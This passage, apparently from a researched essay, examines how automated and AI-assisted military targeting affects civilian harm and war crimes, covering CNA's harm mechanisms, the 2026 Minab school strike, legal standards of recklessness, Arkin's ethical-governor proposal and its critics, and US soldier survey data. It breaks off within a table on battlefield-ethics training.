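# Which causes of civilian harm automated targeting removes and which it amplifies

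## How military attacks harm civilians, and when that is a war crime

Automated targeting is the use of software to find, identify, select or attack targets in war, with or without a person approving each attack. It is already routine in the US military. More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

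Automated targeting could reduce war crimes without reducing civilian deaths. Its supporters argue that machines would commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do because machines feel no fear, anger or wish for revenge, but lawful military operations also harm civilians. Civilian harm means the death or injury of civilians, or damage to what they depend on. A war crime is a serious violation of the laws of war for which a court can punish an individual, normally only if that person had a guilty state of mind. Whether civilian harm results from a war crime depends on how the attack went wrong and on what the attackers knew at the time.

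Most of the detailed evidence on these points is about US attacks, because researchers have obtained more casualty records from the US than from any other country. The causes of civilian harm may be different for other armed forces.

### From intelligence to attack

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* lists the six phases of the targeting cycle in US doctrine: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. NATO's version is much the same. In practice, a planned strike begins with intelligence such as satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls, and phone locations. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, follows a fictional strike that uses kinds of software advanced militaries already use. Algorithms scan satellite images for changes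 and flag unmarked trucks at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text message in a regional dialect that the analyst cannot read. Software intercepts the message and produces a translation containing the words "launching soon".

Analysts then put people, vehicles or buildings on a target list, and before a strike someone has to confirm that each target is what the list says it is. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, US forces said they had used AI to compile and sort their list. *AI, international law, and the Minab test* reports that the software was Maven together with Claude, Anthropic's generative AI system, and that more than 1,000 strikes followed in the first 24 hours. In the Airwars story, the software matches the phone to a 30-year-old man. It uses his calls, social media contacts and camera footage to give him a risk score of seven out of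 ten, which is the threshold for counting him as an enemy fighter. The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence.

Next, the attacking force estimates how many civilians the strike would harm, given the weapon and the surroundings. Palantir sells software for this step that makes operators search chosen data sources for schools, hospitals and housing near a target, according to *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. A commander then approves or refuses the strike, with advice from a military lawyer, and a crew carries it out if it is approved. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, decide whether to strike again and, in some forces, look for civilian casualties. When a target appears suddenly or troops come under fire, the force can go through the whole sequence in minutes and skip several checks.

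Every system in the Airwars story is a decision support system, meaning software that proposes or ranks targets, or gathers information on them, for a person to decide on. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The distinction depends on whether a person has to act between the software's output and the strike, not on how sophisticated the software is. It is harder to apply in practice. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions. An analyst with three minutes and a translation she cannot check does approve the target, but she adds little to the software's output.

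### Six ways in which civilians come to harm

The most useful classification of how attacks harm civilians comes from CNA, an American research organisation that studies military operations for the US government. Its analysts first studied friendly fire. In one incident from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they found that a pilot had correct information about a threat but matched it to the wrong location, and hit civilians and friendly troops there. They then examined about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) sorts these incidents into two categories. In misidentification, the attacker mistakes civilians for a military target and strikes them. In collateral damage, the attacker strikes a real military target and also harms civilians.

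The scheme covers only accidental or inadvertent harm and civilian deaths that an attacker foresees and accepts as lawful. It does not cover deliberate attacks on civilians, so the last row of the table is an addition, and CNA's figures cannot show what share of all civilian deaths is deliberate.

| Mechanism | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception (misidentification) | The attacker reads the appearance or behaviour of civilians as a threat | A father with failing brakes rolls towards a checkpoint. A soldier takes the car for a bomb and fires |
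| Misassociation (misidentification) | The attacker attaches correct information about a real target to the wrong person, vehicle or place | A drone crew follows a militia leader's white van into a tunnel and a baker's white van out of it |
| Anticipated harm (collateral damage) | The attacker expects civilian casualties and accepts them | Planners bomb an ammunition depot knowing that a caretaker's family lives beside the gate |
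| Unanticipated presence (collateral damage) | The attacker does not know that civilians are there | Snipers hold the roof of a house. A family is hiding in the cellar |
| Unanticipated effects (collateral damage) | The weapon does more than the attacker expected, or something else | A bomb sets off explosives that nobody knew about, and the blast brings down the flats across the street |
| Deliberate attack | The attacker knows that the victims are civilians | A soldier whose friend died that morning shoots a farmer he knows to be unarmed |

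Two of the rows each cover several situations. Civilians may already have been in the building, may have moved in after the estimate, or may walk into view in the last seconds. Lewis and Ilachinski call the last case transient presence and count it among the leading causes of harm in recent US operations, partly because drone operators tend to zoom in just before they fire and lose sight of the surrounding area. Unanticipated effects include a weapon that misses, a weapon that hits its target but also damages the house next door, and secondary explosions. In most of the collateral damage cases that CNA reviewed, nobody had expected civilian casualties.

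The distinction between the two families matters in practice. Between 2006 and 2008, the forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian harm on the assumption that they were hitting real targets with civilians nearby, but incidents kept rising. Lewis and Ilachinski write that about half the time the target itself had been civilian. A more precise bomb does not protect civilians when they are the target.

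### What went wrong, and why

A mechanism describes what went wrong in an attack, such as hitting the wrong car, but not why it happened. The gunner may have been frightened, the crew may have been in a hurry, the map may have been old, or a rule may have let them fire on weak evidence.

When soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan shot at approaching cars and killed civilians, they had nearly always mistaken the civilians for a threat. Fear of car bombs is an obvious cause, and CNA found that troops tended to fire from much farther away than self-defence required. But it also found that drivers could not see a soldier waving in the dust, and that some took a green warning laser as a signal to go. Some checkpoints stood just around a bend, which left drivers and soldiers too little time to react. Calmer soldiers would have helped in some of these cases, but a road sign or a rumble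 strip would have done more in others.

One cause can also contribute to several mechanisms. Haste makes a crew more likely both to lose track of a vehicle and to miss a family in a cellar. Sometimes the cause doesn't involve emotion. Lewis and Ilachinski describe an artillery procedure in which gunners place their first rounds beyond the target, on the side away from their own troops, and then correct their aim. This is sensible in open country, but in a town the first rounds may land on people nobody has looked for.

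Emotion and misidentification overlap as causes of civilian deaths, because fear can lead a soldier to misidentify a target. If a terrified soldier mistakes a family car for a threat and fires on it, the investigator may record only "misidentification" and not the fear. Statistics sorted by mechanism can therefore understate the role of emotion, though this does not mean that emotion is behind every error.

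The strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how long the chain of causes behind civilian harm can be. It killed between 150 and 175 people by different counts, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards base, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it as part of that base about ten years after a wall had separated the two. This is close to a misassociation, because information that was once correct had stayed attached to a building it no longer described. In March, according to Just Security, officials thought a fault in AI targeting tools was unlikely. By September, however, Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI, according to American reports relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). An analyst had noticed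 the building's new use in 2019, but had recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at the command in charge had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules in the laws of war govern such attacks. *Distinction* means that an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects, and when in doubt must presume that a school or a home is civilian. *Proportionality* forbids attacks on military targets when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It therefore allows an attacker to kill civilians knowingly, within limits, and whether an attack is lawful under this rule depends on what the attacker could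 expect beforehand. The rule on *precautions* requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to keep taking care throughout the attack.

Lawyers who applied these rules to Minab disagree about whether the attack breached distinction. Bill Boothby, a former senior legal officer of Britain's Royal Air Force, thinks it appears to have done so because its target was in fact civilian. He leaves the question of whether the attackers took enough care to the official inquiry (Boothby 2026, *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*). Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, doubts that the attack breached distinction if the attackers honestly believed the school was part of the base. He also sets proportionality aside, because people who believe they are bombing a barracks have no expected civilian deaths to weigh. He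 thinks the attackers almost certainly breached the duty to take precautions, since a look at the site would have shown a playground and brightly painted walls.

Not every breach of the law is a war crime. The Third Geneva Convention, Rona points out, entitles prisoners of war to musical instruments, but withholding them is not a war crime. Nor is the failure to take precautions a crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). Rona, who helped draft the accompanying list of the elements of each crime, recalls that the drafters left this failure out on purpose because they thought its standards too vague to support a criminal charge. The failure can still serve as evidence. Marta Bo argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that a gross failure to verify a target may help to prove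 that the attackers intended to hit civilians or accepted the risk of doing so.

### Intent, recklessness and mistake

The war crime of attacking civilians depends on the attacker's state of mind. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a building that is full of civilians and has no military use.

- If he wanted them dead, he acted with purpose.
- If he knew that they were civilians and struck for some other reason, he acted with knowledge.
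- If an aide had warned him that the map was ten years old and the building might be a school, and he went ahead without checking, he was reckless: he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- If it never occurred to him to ask, though a competent commander would have asked, he was negligent.
- If he checked everything he could and was still wrong, he made an honest and reasonable mistake.

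Purpose or knowledge is a sufficient mental state for this crime under every reading of the law. Negligence is generally not enough, and a reasonable mistake is not a crime under any reading. Interpretations differ on whether recklessness is enough, which civil-law countries discuss under the roughly equivalent term *dolus eventualis*.

Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, make the fullest case that recklessness is enough for a war crime. They start from the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". The International Committee of the Red Cross has long taken that word to cover someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. Its readings of the law carry much weight, though not every state treats them as authoritative. Trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the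 *Galić* case in 2003 that a person who "recklessly attacks civilians acts 'wilfully'", while mere negligence falls short, and later judgments repeated this. The Special Court for Sierra Leone accepted a similar standard, awareness of a substantial likelihood, for people who plan, order or assist crimes. Hathaway and Khan concede that the case law is not entirely consistent. The Yugoslav tribunal itself held that recklessness was not enough for one form of murder.

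The Rome Statute, by contrast, requires "intent and knowledge" unless it provides otherwise (Article 30), and it excuses a mistake of fact that removes the required state of mind (Article 32). An honest belief that a school is a barracks is thus a defence before the ICC, even if the belief was unreasonable. The drafters considered including recklessness but dropped it. One group of ICC judges interpreted the Statute to include it in *Lubanga* in 2007, but another rejected that interpretation in *Bemba* in 2009, and the appeals judges also rejected it in 2014.

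Hathaway and Khan accept all this as a description of the ICC, but they reject extending it to war crimes in general. The ICC is a court of last resort for the gravest cases, so a high threshold suits it, and under Article 10 the Statute does not limit international law for other purposes. Some scholars nevertheless apply the Statute's standard more broadly. Marko Milanovic relies on it when he discusses international criminal law. Kevin Jon Heller went further over flight MH17, the airliner that pro-Russian separatists shot down over Ukraine in 2014, apparently believing it was a military transport. He argued that the attack was murder under domestic law but not a war crime under either the Rome Statute or the Yugoslav tribunal's case law.

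Jens Ohlin argues that if recklessness counts as intent, every commander who foresees lawful collateral damage has intentionally attacked civilians, and the proportionality rule can no longer permit such attacks. He would prefer that states create a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan answer that collateral damage is a separate issue, and they seem to be right. Recklessness means taking an *unjustifiable* risk, while proportionality sets out when the risk to bystanders is justified. A commander who bombs a military depot beside a cottage also has no doubt that the depot is a military target.

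The precedents cited for punishing reckless attacks bear little resemblance to targeting errors, which weakens the argument. *Delalić* concerned the killing of detainees in a prison camp, and *Strugar* concerned artillery fire without regard to military targets. The closest parallel, which was never prosecuted, occurred in 1999, when a NATO pilot bombed a railway bridge in Serbia just as a train reached it, then fired a second bomb that also hit the train. Ten people died. The committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor accepted recklessness as the standard, split over whether the second bomb met it, and recommended no investigation. It seems that the law outside the ICC allows reckless mistakes to be punished, but that hardly anyone has used it against an air force.

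American practice is narrower still. Kumar (2026) explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. Past US inquiries into mistaken strikes did not investigate them as possible war crimes. After the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, sixteen service members received administrative punishments and none faced criminal charges. Hathaway and Khan know of no court that has held a US service member criminally responsible for a mistaken strike in the counterterrorism campaigns. Rona believes that the US War Crimes Act covers failures to take precautions, through a 1907 treaty that protects buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. The treaty does not list schools, so he has to argue that it covers them too. For Minab, Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty more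 realistic. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school, but a conviction would not be for a war crime.

### Two counts that can move apart

Most mistaken killings are therefore not counted as war crimes, and neither are civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and lawfully accepted. A change in how armies fight can reduce civilian deaths while increasing war crimes, or the reverse.

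Automated targeting could reduce war crimes and still kill more civilians. In a hypothetical example, soldiers carry out 100 attacks. In two of them they murder ten civilians in total, and in five others they make honest mistakes that kill four civilians each. That makes 30 civilian deaths and two war crimes. An automated force that replaces them never attacks civilians on purpose, and it makes mistakes in 2 per cent of attacks instead of 5. But because it finds targets faster, it carries out 1,000 attacks. Its 20 mistakes, at four deaths each, kill 80 civilians, and none of them is a war crime.

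Conversely, software proposed by Lewis and Ilachinski could save many lives while preventing few or no war crimes. It would warn a crew when someone walks into the target area, or when the van on the screen is no longer the one they were following. Few of the deaths it prevented would have been crimes.

How much of the harm from automated targeting can count as a war crime depends on whether recklessness is enough for guilt, which is disputed. If only intent and knowledge count, a machine's error will almost never amount to a war crime, however many people it kills. If recklessness is enough, an official who learns that a system keeps marking civilians as fighters and leaves it running could be guilty of one. Hathaway and Khan ask what someone owes if they set up such a system without meaning any harm, but they leave the question open. It is clearer that the state must make reparation for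 its forces' breaches of the laws of war, even when no individual has committed a crime.

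## The argument that machines without fear or anger would commit fewer war crimes

The best-known case for letting machines attack on their own comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Arkin, whose research the US Army helped to fund, does not expect robots to behave perfectly in battle. He expects them to behave better than soldiers, and he thinks soldiers have set a low bar. His argument runs as follows:

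1. Soldiers regularly break the laws of war. Arkin cites histories of atrocity and a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq.
2. The causes include revenge after heavy losses, frustration, contempt for the enemy, weak leadership and poor training. Fear also pushes soldiers towards crime.
3. A robot does not need to protect itself. If it cannot tell who is in front of it, it can hold fire and risk destruction, where a soldier might shoot first.
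4. A robot has no anger or panic. Nor need it fall into "scenario fulfilment", the habit under stress of fitting new facts to the story one already expects. Arkin thinks this habit contributed to the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988.
5. Robots will eventually have better sensors than people, such as radar that sees through walls, and will combine information from more sources faster.

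He concludes that robots could in time obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would die. Robots could also watch the soldiers beside them and report crimes, though an unarmed camera could do that too.

Arkin tends to treat war crimes and civilian deaths as the same thing. He defines an atrocity as the killing of any civilian, or of a fighter who has surrendered or is wounded, regardless of what the killer knew. By that definition, a lawful bombing that kills a caretaker's family beside an ammunition depot is an atrocity. His list of causes comes from military writing about why troops commit crimes, but he uses it to support a claim about civilian deaths in general, most of which may have other causes.

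### Arkin's conditions and the ethical governor

Arkin hedges the proposal heavily. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he called his work "baby-steps"; his laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. Arkin (2015) would limit the robots to narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone. They would work alongside soldiers, and a person could override them at any time. He supports a moratorium until research settles whether such machines can protect civilians better than soldiers do, and is "not averse to a ban" if they cannot.

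Arkin also wants to limit the robots to high-intensity wars between states and keep them out of counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians. This condition weakens the argument considerably, because his evidence comes from the kind of war he would exclude. The troops whose survey answers alarmed him were fighting insurgents in Iraq, and most of the detailed casualty records come from similar wars.

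Arkin proposes an "ethical governor" to keep a robot within the law. This is software that sits between the part of the robot that picks targets and the weapon. Noel Sharkey, a fellow roboticist and one of Arkin's main critics, describes the design in *Killing Made Easy* (2012). Programmers turn the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when and against whom it may use force) into prohibitions and obligations. The governor checks each shot against these before the weapon fires, and blocks it if it breaks a prohibition or if no obligation requires it. Sharkey repeats an example from *The Economist* in which a drone is about to hit a car full of terrorists as the car overtakes a school bus. The drone waits until the car is clear of the bus, then fires.

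The governor can only apply its rules to the facts it receives. If the robot mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the shot breaks none of those rules. A governor would probably have allowed the strike on the school in Minab, because the intelligence database still listed the building as part of a military base.

### The version that governments put forward

The US government has made a humanitarian argument of its own, and emotion plays almost no part in it. The fullest statement is the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It gives five ways in which automation could reduce civilian casualties, lawful or not:

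- Mines and shells could destroy or disarm themselves once they have no further use.
- Software could search hours of drone video and make commanders more aware of civilians nearby.
- Better modelling could predict a weapon's effects more accurately, and more often.
- Weapons that find and track targets themselves could strike more precisely, with smaller warheads.
- Robots could scout ahead of troops, who would then less often have to shoot back at once in self-defence.

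The last of these is closest to Arkin's argument, but the reason the US gives is that troops under fire have little time for precautions, not that they are afraid. Microphones that locate a gunman in under a second can help even calm troops.

Much of the paper's evidence concerns weapons that hit targets a person has already chosen. US aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years, with hundreds of sorties, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. That is good evidence that guidance reduces the number of bombs needed and probably spares bystanders, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine would have picked the right bridge.

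The United States continued this argument in a 2019 paper, which added that the technology could help investigators look into possible violations, and in a 2020 statement, which repeated the five benefits. Its emphasis has since changed. In 2025 it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted shared understandings on "responsible development and use". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) identifies three arguments that recur in US interventions at the talks: existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, fixed standards of control would handicap US forces against enemies who ignore them, and people remain accountable throughout. None of these depends on whether autonomous weapons would spare civilians. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

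That November, governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The US, Russia and Israel opposed one, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to Le Poidevin's *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so a few objectors were able to block the treaty mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will instead spend two years drafting a text, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding.

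### How much of the problem is emotion

Arkin's critics accept that soldiers commit crimes but dispute how many do. Duck of Minerva's *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* (2017), a post on an international relations blog, points out that about 90 per cent of the troops in the Iraq survey did not report mistreating civilians. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which every man who had been in heavy combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. That figure combines witnesses and killers, so it cannot show how many men killed non-combatants. These objections do not refute Arkin, because a robot would only need to do better than soldiers actually do, but they make that standard higher than he suggests.

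A bigger difficulty for the argument is that only three of the eleven causes Arkin lists are plainly emotions: revenge, frustration and pleasure in the power to kill. Fear is not on the list; Arkin takes it from a remark by the philosopher Michael Walzer. Most of the other causes concern the organisation or its situation, such as rapid turnover of officers, unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to identify and pressure for a high body count. A robot can also receive an unclear order, and a commander under pressure for a high body count can set its targets to raise the count.

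The claim about self-protection holds up better. A robot has no life to lose, and waiting is often the best way to find out whether someone is a civilian. But somebody has to decide how long the robot should wait. In 2007 the US sent three armed ground robots to Iraq at a reported $200,000 each and apparently never used them in action. Sharkey relays a joke among US special forces that the Taliban would tip such a robot over and take its machine gun. A commander who expects that has a reason to let the robot shoot sooner. Arkin wants robots to work alongside soldiers, which adds another reason, because a robot that holds fire may then put those soldiers at risk. In that case, fear can still affect the decision to shoot, through the person who chooses the robot's settings.

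Scenario fulfilment is harder to design out than Arkin implies. Stress does not distort software, but a system that learns from past examples also interprets new cases based on old ones. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), warn that the human tendency to see patterns where there are none can end up built into the algorithm. Dawes (2022), in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, gives the civilian example of Amazon's hiring software, which marked down women without malfunctioning, because it reflected the information it had learned from. A targeting system that has learned from a war in which most men in pickup trucks were fighters will tend to classify other men in pickup trucks as fighters.

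### Mercy and the reluctance to kill

Emotions also stop people from killing. Sharkey points out that a robot that cannot feel anger cannot feel sympathy or remorse either. He draws on the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who concluded from interviews with Second World War infantry that only 15 to 20 per cent of riflemen were able or willing to fire. Of 27,574 muskets left on the field at Gettysburg, 90 per cent were still loaded, and one had been loaded 23 times.

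This is weak evidence about civilians. Sharkey concedes that Marshall's methods have been sharply criticized, and a musket loaded with 23 charges may be a sign of panic rather than conscience. In any case, these soldiers failed to shoot enemy soldiers, whom the law allowed them to kill. Arkin also cites Marshall's interviews, but as a sign that soldiers lacked "offensive spirit".

Mercy protects civilians when a person holds back from a shot that looks permissible. Sharkey mentions children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. The insurgents may be lawful targets, so the children are the more telling case. A soldier who sees their faces may understand what a rule about rifles misses. Renic and Schwarz quote the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, who made the same point from the victim's side, that someone facing a machine cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity.

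Arkin replies that people who call war an inherently human endeavour must say the same of atrocities. He argues that a robot would not need all of a person's moral faculties to outperform soldiers in a narrow mission, and that it could hold fire more often than they do because it would not be risking its life. He has also worked on giving robots something like guilt, so that they would change their behaviour after breaking a norm. Sharkey finds such language misleading and would rather speak of safety constraints, which he thinks might well reduce civilian casualties.

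Whether emotion saves more civilians than it kills is a factual question, and neither man has the data to answer it. The evidence is also lopsided, because investigators look into killings but hardly anyone records when a soldier decides not to shoot. Duck of Minerva makes a similar complaint about the Iraq survey, which could not measure actions troops never took.

Sharkey argues that distance has always made killing easier, because it reduces both the fear of dying and the reluctance to kill. Arkin shares part of this worry and writes of "numbed killing" by drone crews in Nevada, who can forget that people die at the other end. He takes this as a reason to build restraint into the weapon, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that people are more careful when they are out of danger.

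### Killing on orders

Some soldiers who kill civilians are in control of themselves and doing what their superiors want. Renic and Schwarz accept that rage and hatred lead to murder, but argue that Arkin's side of the debate leaves out cold, organised violence. In the Second Boer War, British columns swept the country in drives that resembled a sporting shoot, and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, US commanders measured success by the body count, which gave units a reason to treat anyone in peasant clothing as the enemy.

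Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who argued that inhibitions against violence weaken when an authority approves it, when it becomes routine, and when the victims no longer seem human. They think autonomous weapons intensify all three conditions, because operators defer to a computer whose workings they do not understand, people make fewer decisions, and targets are reduced to patterns in data. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) extends the argument to "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice.

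Human soldiers carried out these historical campaigns, so human feeling was evidently not a reliable obstacle, though it was some obstacle. Dawes, who studied Japanese and other war criminals of the Second World War in his earlier work, describes ordinary men whom armies trained step by step to overcome their inhibitions, which nobody has to do with a machine.

Arkin answers that the governor would block an unlawful order like any other unlawful shot. He admits that armies may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse, but believes there are good answers to this. How well the governor protects civilians depends largely on who can change its rules. A prohibition on firing at clinics would stop a vengeful sergeant who has no access to the software, but not a high command that can rewrite it, and Dawes expects people to program and reprogram these weapons as they see fit. The US paper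 *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes the key issue as making sure that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. That protects civilians if the commander means to obey the law, but if he does not, using machines instead of soldiers removes people who might have refused his orders.

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller objects that autonomous weapons only execute the rules people have programmed and do not decide anything. Renic and Schwarz respond that engineers train these systems as well as program them, so nobody can be sure how the systems will behave in the confusion of a war zone. Schwarz and Renic (2025) replied to Heller again in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. Heller's description supports his opponents' case on the narrower matter of criminal orders, because a weapon that executes whatever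 rules it has will also execute criminal ones.

### Telling civilians from fighters

Sharkey's main objection is that a robot cannot obey a rule against shooting civilians unless it can recognise one. Programmers would need a precise definition of a civilian, which the law does not supply. The First Additional Protocol defines a civilian, in essence, as anyone who is not a combatant. The robot would also need sensors that could apply the definition, and Sharkey wrote in 2012 that sensors could identify a human being, or at least an animal, but not much else. He imagined a robot killing a little girl who points her ice cream at it to offer it some.

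Image recognition has improved enormously since then, and software that can tell an ice cream from a pistol is now common. But this solves only part of the problem, because when fighters wear no uniform, a civilian and an insurgent can look exactly alike, and the difference lies in what they are doing and why. Proportionality is harder still, because there is no agreed unit for comparing a dead child with a destroyed rocket launcher. Sharkey acknowledges that commanders have no formula either, but he would leave the judgement to them because they can be held accountable for it.

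Arkin acknowledges that telling fighters from civilians is still unsolved, and lists it among the "daunting problems", along with recognising people who are wounded or surrendering. But he rejects the conclusion that it is impossible, pointing out that sceptics could once have said the same of submarines and space stations. The narrow missions he proposes would also make the task easier, since a robot guarding a demilitarised zone should meet few civilians. A robot that is unsure can also wait, which is a reasonable answer as long as the robot can detect its own uncertainty, but does not protect civilians from a confident mistake.

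### What the argument predicts

Arkin's argument is partly a claim about what causes civilian harm, so we can test it against the record of wars fought by people. If fear and anger cause much of the harm, it should be concentrated where soldiers are afraid or angry, such as at checkpoints, in the minutes after an ambush, and in units that have just lost a member. Crews who are in no danger and have time to plan should make far fewer fatal mistakes. Harm per attack should fall when a force moves its people out of danger, even if its maps, orders and procedures stay the same.

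Renic and Schwarz would expect restraint to weaken as killing becomes remote and routine. They point to the US drone programme, which officials first justified as a response to confirmed senior terrorists, but whose targeting standards then loosened. The US argument of 2018 implies instead that, if bad information is the main problem, harm should fall as information improves, whatever the crew feels.

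These predictions need checking separately for war crimes and for civilian deaths. Anger may explain many murders by soldiers but very few of the deaths in air strikes. Dawes holds that the great majority of civilian suffering in war comes from collateral damage, mistakes and harm that armies have come to accept as normal, but he gives no figures.

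## What soldier surveys and war crimes inquiries say about anger, fear and orders

The best statistical evidence that emotion leads soldiers to abuse civilians comes from a mental health survey. The US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV), sent to Iraq in August 2006, was the first to ask troops how they treated civilians. Arkin based his case for robots partly on the troops' answers.

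### What the troops admitted

The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) states that the team worked from 28 August to 3 October. Harben's report for the Army, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007), says the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and held group discussions. Officials said they had chosen the units with the most combat, according to Jelinek's *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (2007), so the results probably overstate misconduct in the force as a whole, though they do describe the troops most likely to shoot at somebody.

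About 10 per cent of the soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated non-combatants, which meant damaging or destroying Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking a non-combatant, when it was not necessary. A later table in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) shows that 13 per cent of soldiers admitted damaging or destroying property and 6 per cent admitted hitting or kicking a non-combatant. The 13 per cent is hard to reconcile with the Army's figure of 10 per cent for both acts together, and neither publication explains the difference. A survey of 2,195 soldiers a year after the first produced nearly the same results.

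Warner and colleagues list no conduct question about whether a soldier had killed a civilian. They say the questions were deliberately worded softly to encourage honest answers. We can learn little about who kills civilians, or why, from reports of smashed doors and kicks, though either act can be a crime and can turn a town against an army.

The answers about attitudes were worse. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of the troops thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Far more troops did not agree that non-combatants should be treated with respect than admitted to mistreating anyone. Under-reporting surely explains some of this gap, but some of it must also come from soldiers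 who felt contempt for Iraqis and left them alone because of orders, habit, fear of punishment or lack of opportunity.

### Anger, losses and time among civilians

Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who had seen heavy combat and of those who screened positive for a mental health problem. Arkin also quotes the team's finding that violations rose with combat experience, particularly with the loss of a team member, which fits his argument. More than 60 per cent of the troops knew someone who had been seriously injured or killed, or had a casualty in their own team.

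Anger, loss and combat tend to occur together, however, so a simple comparison cannot separate their effects. Warner and colleagues tried to do so with a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They surveyed 421 soldiers from one brigade and scored each soldier's exposure to combat from 0 to 45. Each additional point was associated with about 7 per cent higher odds of having mistreated a civilian, so ten points roughly doubled the odds. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) made no difference once they had accounted for combat exposure. Only 28 soldiers admitted mistreatment, so the estimates for other factors are shaky, and the model did not include anger.

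*Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) measured aggression, which is close to anger. Aggression had the strongest link with unethical conduct, with a coefficient of 0.30, against 0.14 for having witnessed atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and 0.04 for PTSD. But aggression is hard to use as an explanation for acts such as kicking people, because those acts are themselves aggression. Wilk and colleagues set out to test whether unethical conduct was simply a proxy for aggression.

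Opportunity also helps explain why combat predicts abuse. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside their base saw much more fighting and met many more civilians. A soldier who never leaves the base may be furious, but he has few chances to mistreat Iraqi civilians.

The effect of fear is harder to identify in these results because the combat scale included ambushes, nearby explosions and being threatened without being able to respond, all of which can cause both fear and anger. Shootings at checkpoints are better evidence about fear as a cause of death than admissions of kicking and vandalism.

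### An hour of film clips and a talk with the sergeant

MHAT IV also found that over a quarter of soldiers and a third of Marines did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made clear that troops must not mistreat civilians. This is a failure of leadership, and leaders can correct it without changing their troops' anger or fear.

In December 2007 and January 2008, a general in Iraq had his division trained on the treatment of civilians. Every soldier was supposed to attend a session of 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught their immediate subordinates, who taught theirs, down to small groups of soldiers who fought together. Soldiers watched scenes from films such as *Platoon*, in which American soldiers take revenge on Vietnamese villagers, and discussed what they should do in their own area. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade, questioned before the training,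 with 421 from the same brigade, questioned three to four months after it.

| Soldiers who said that they... | All soldiers surveyed, 2006 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed non-combatants | 37% | 30% | 21% |
| had damaged property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 5% |
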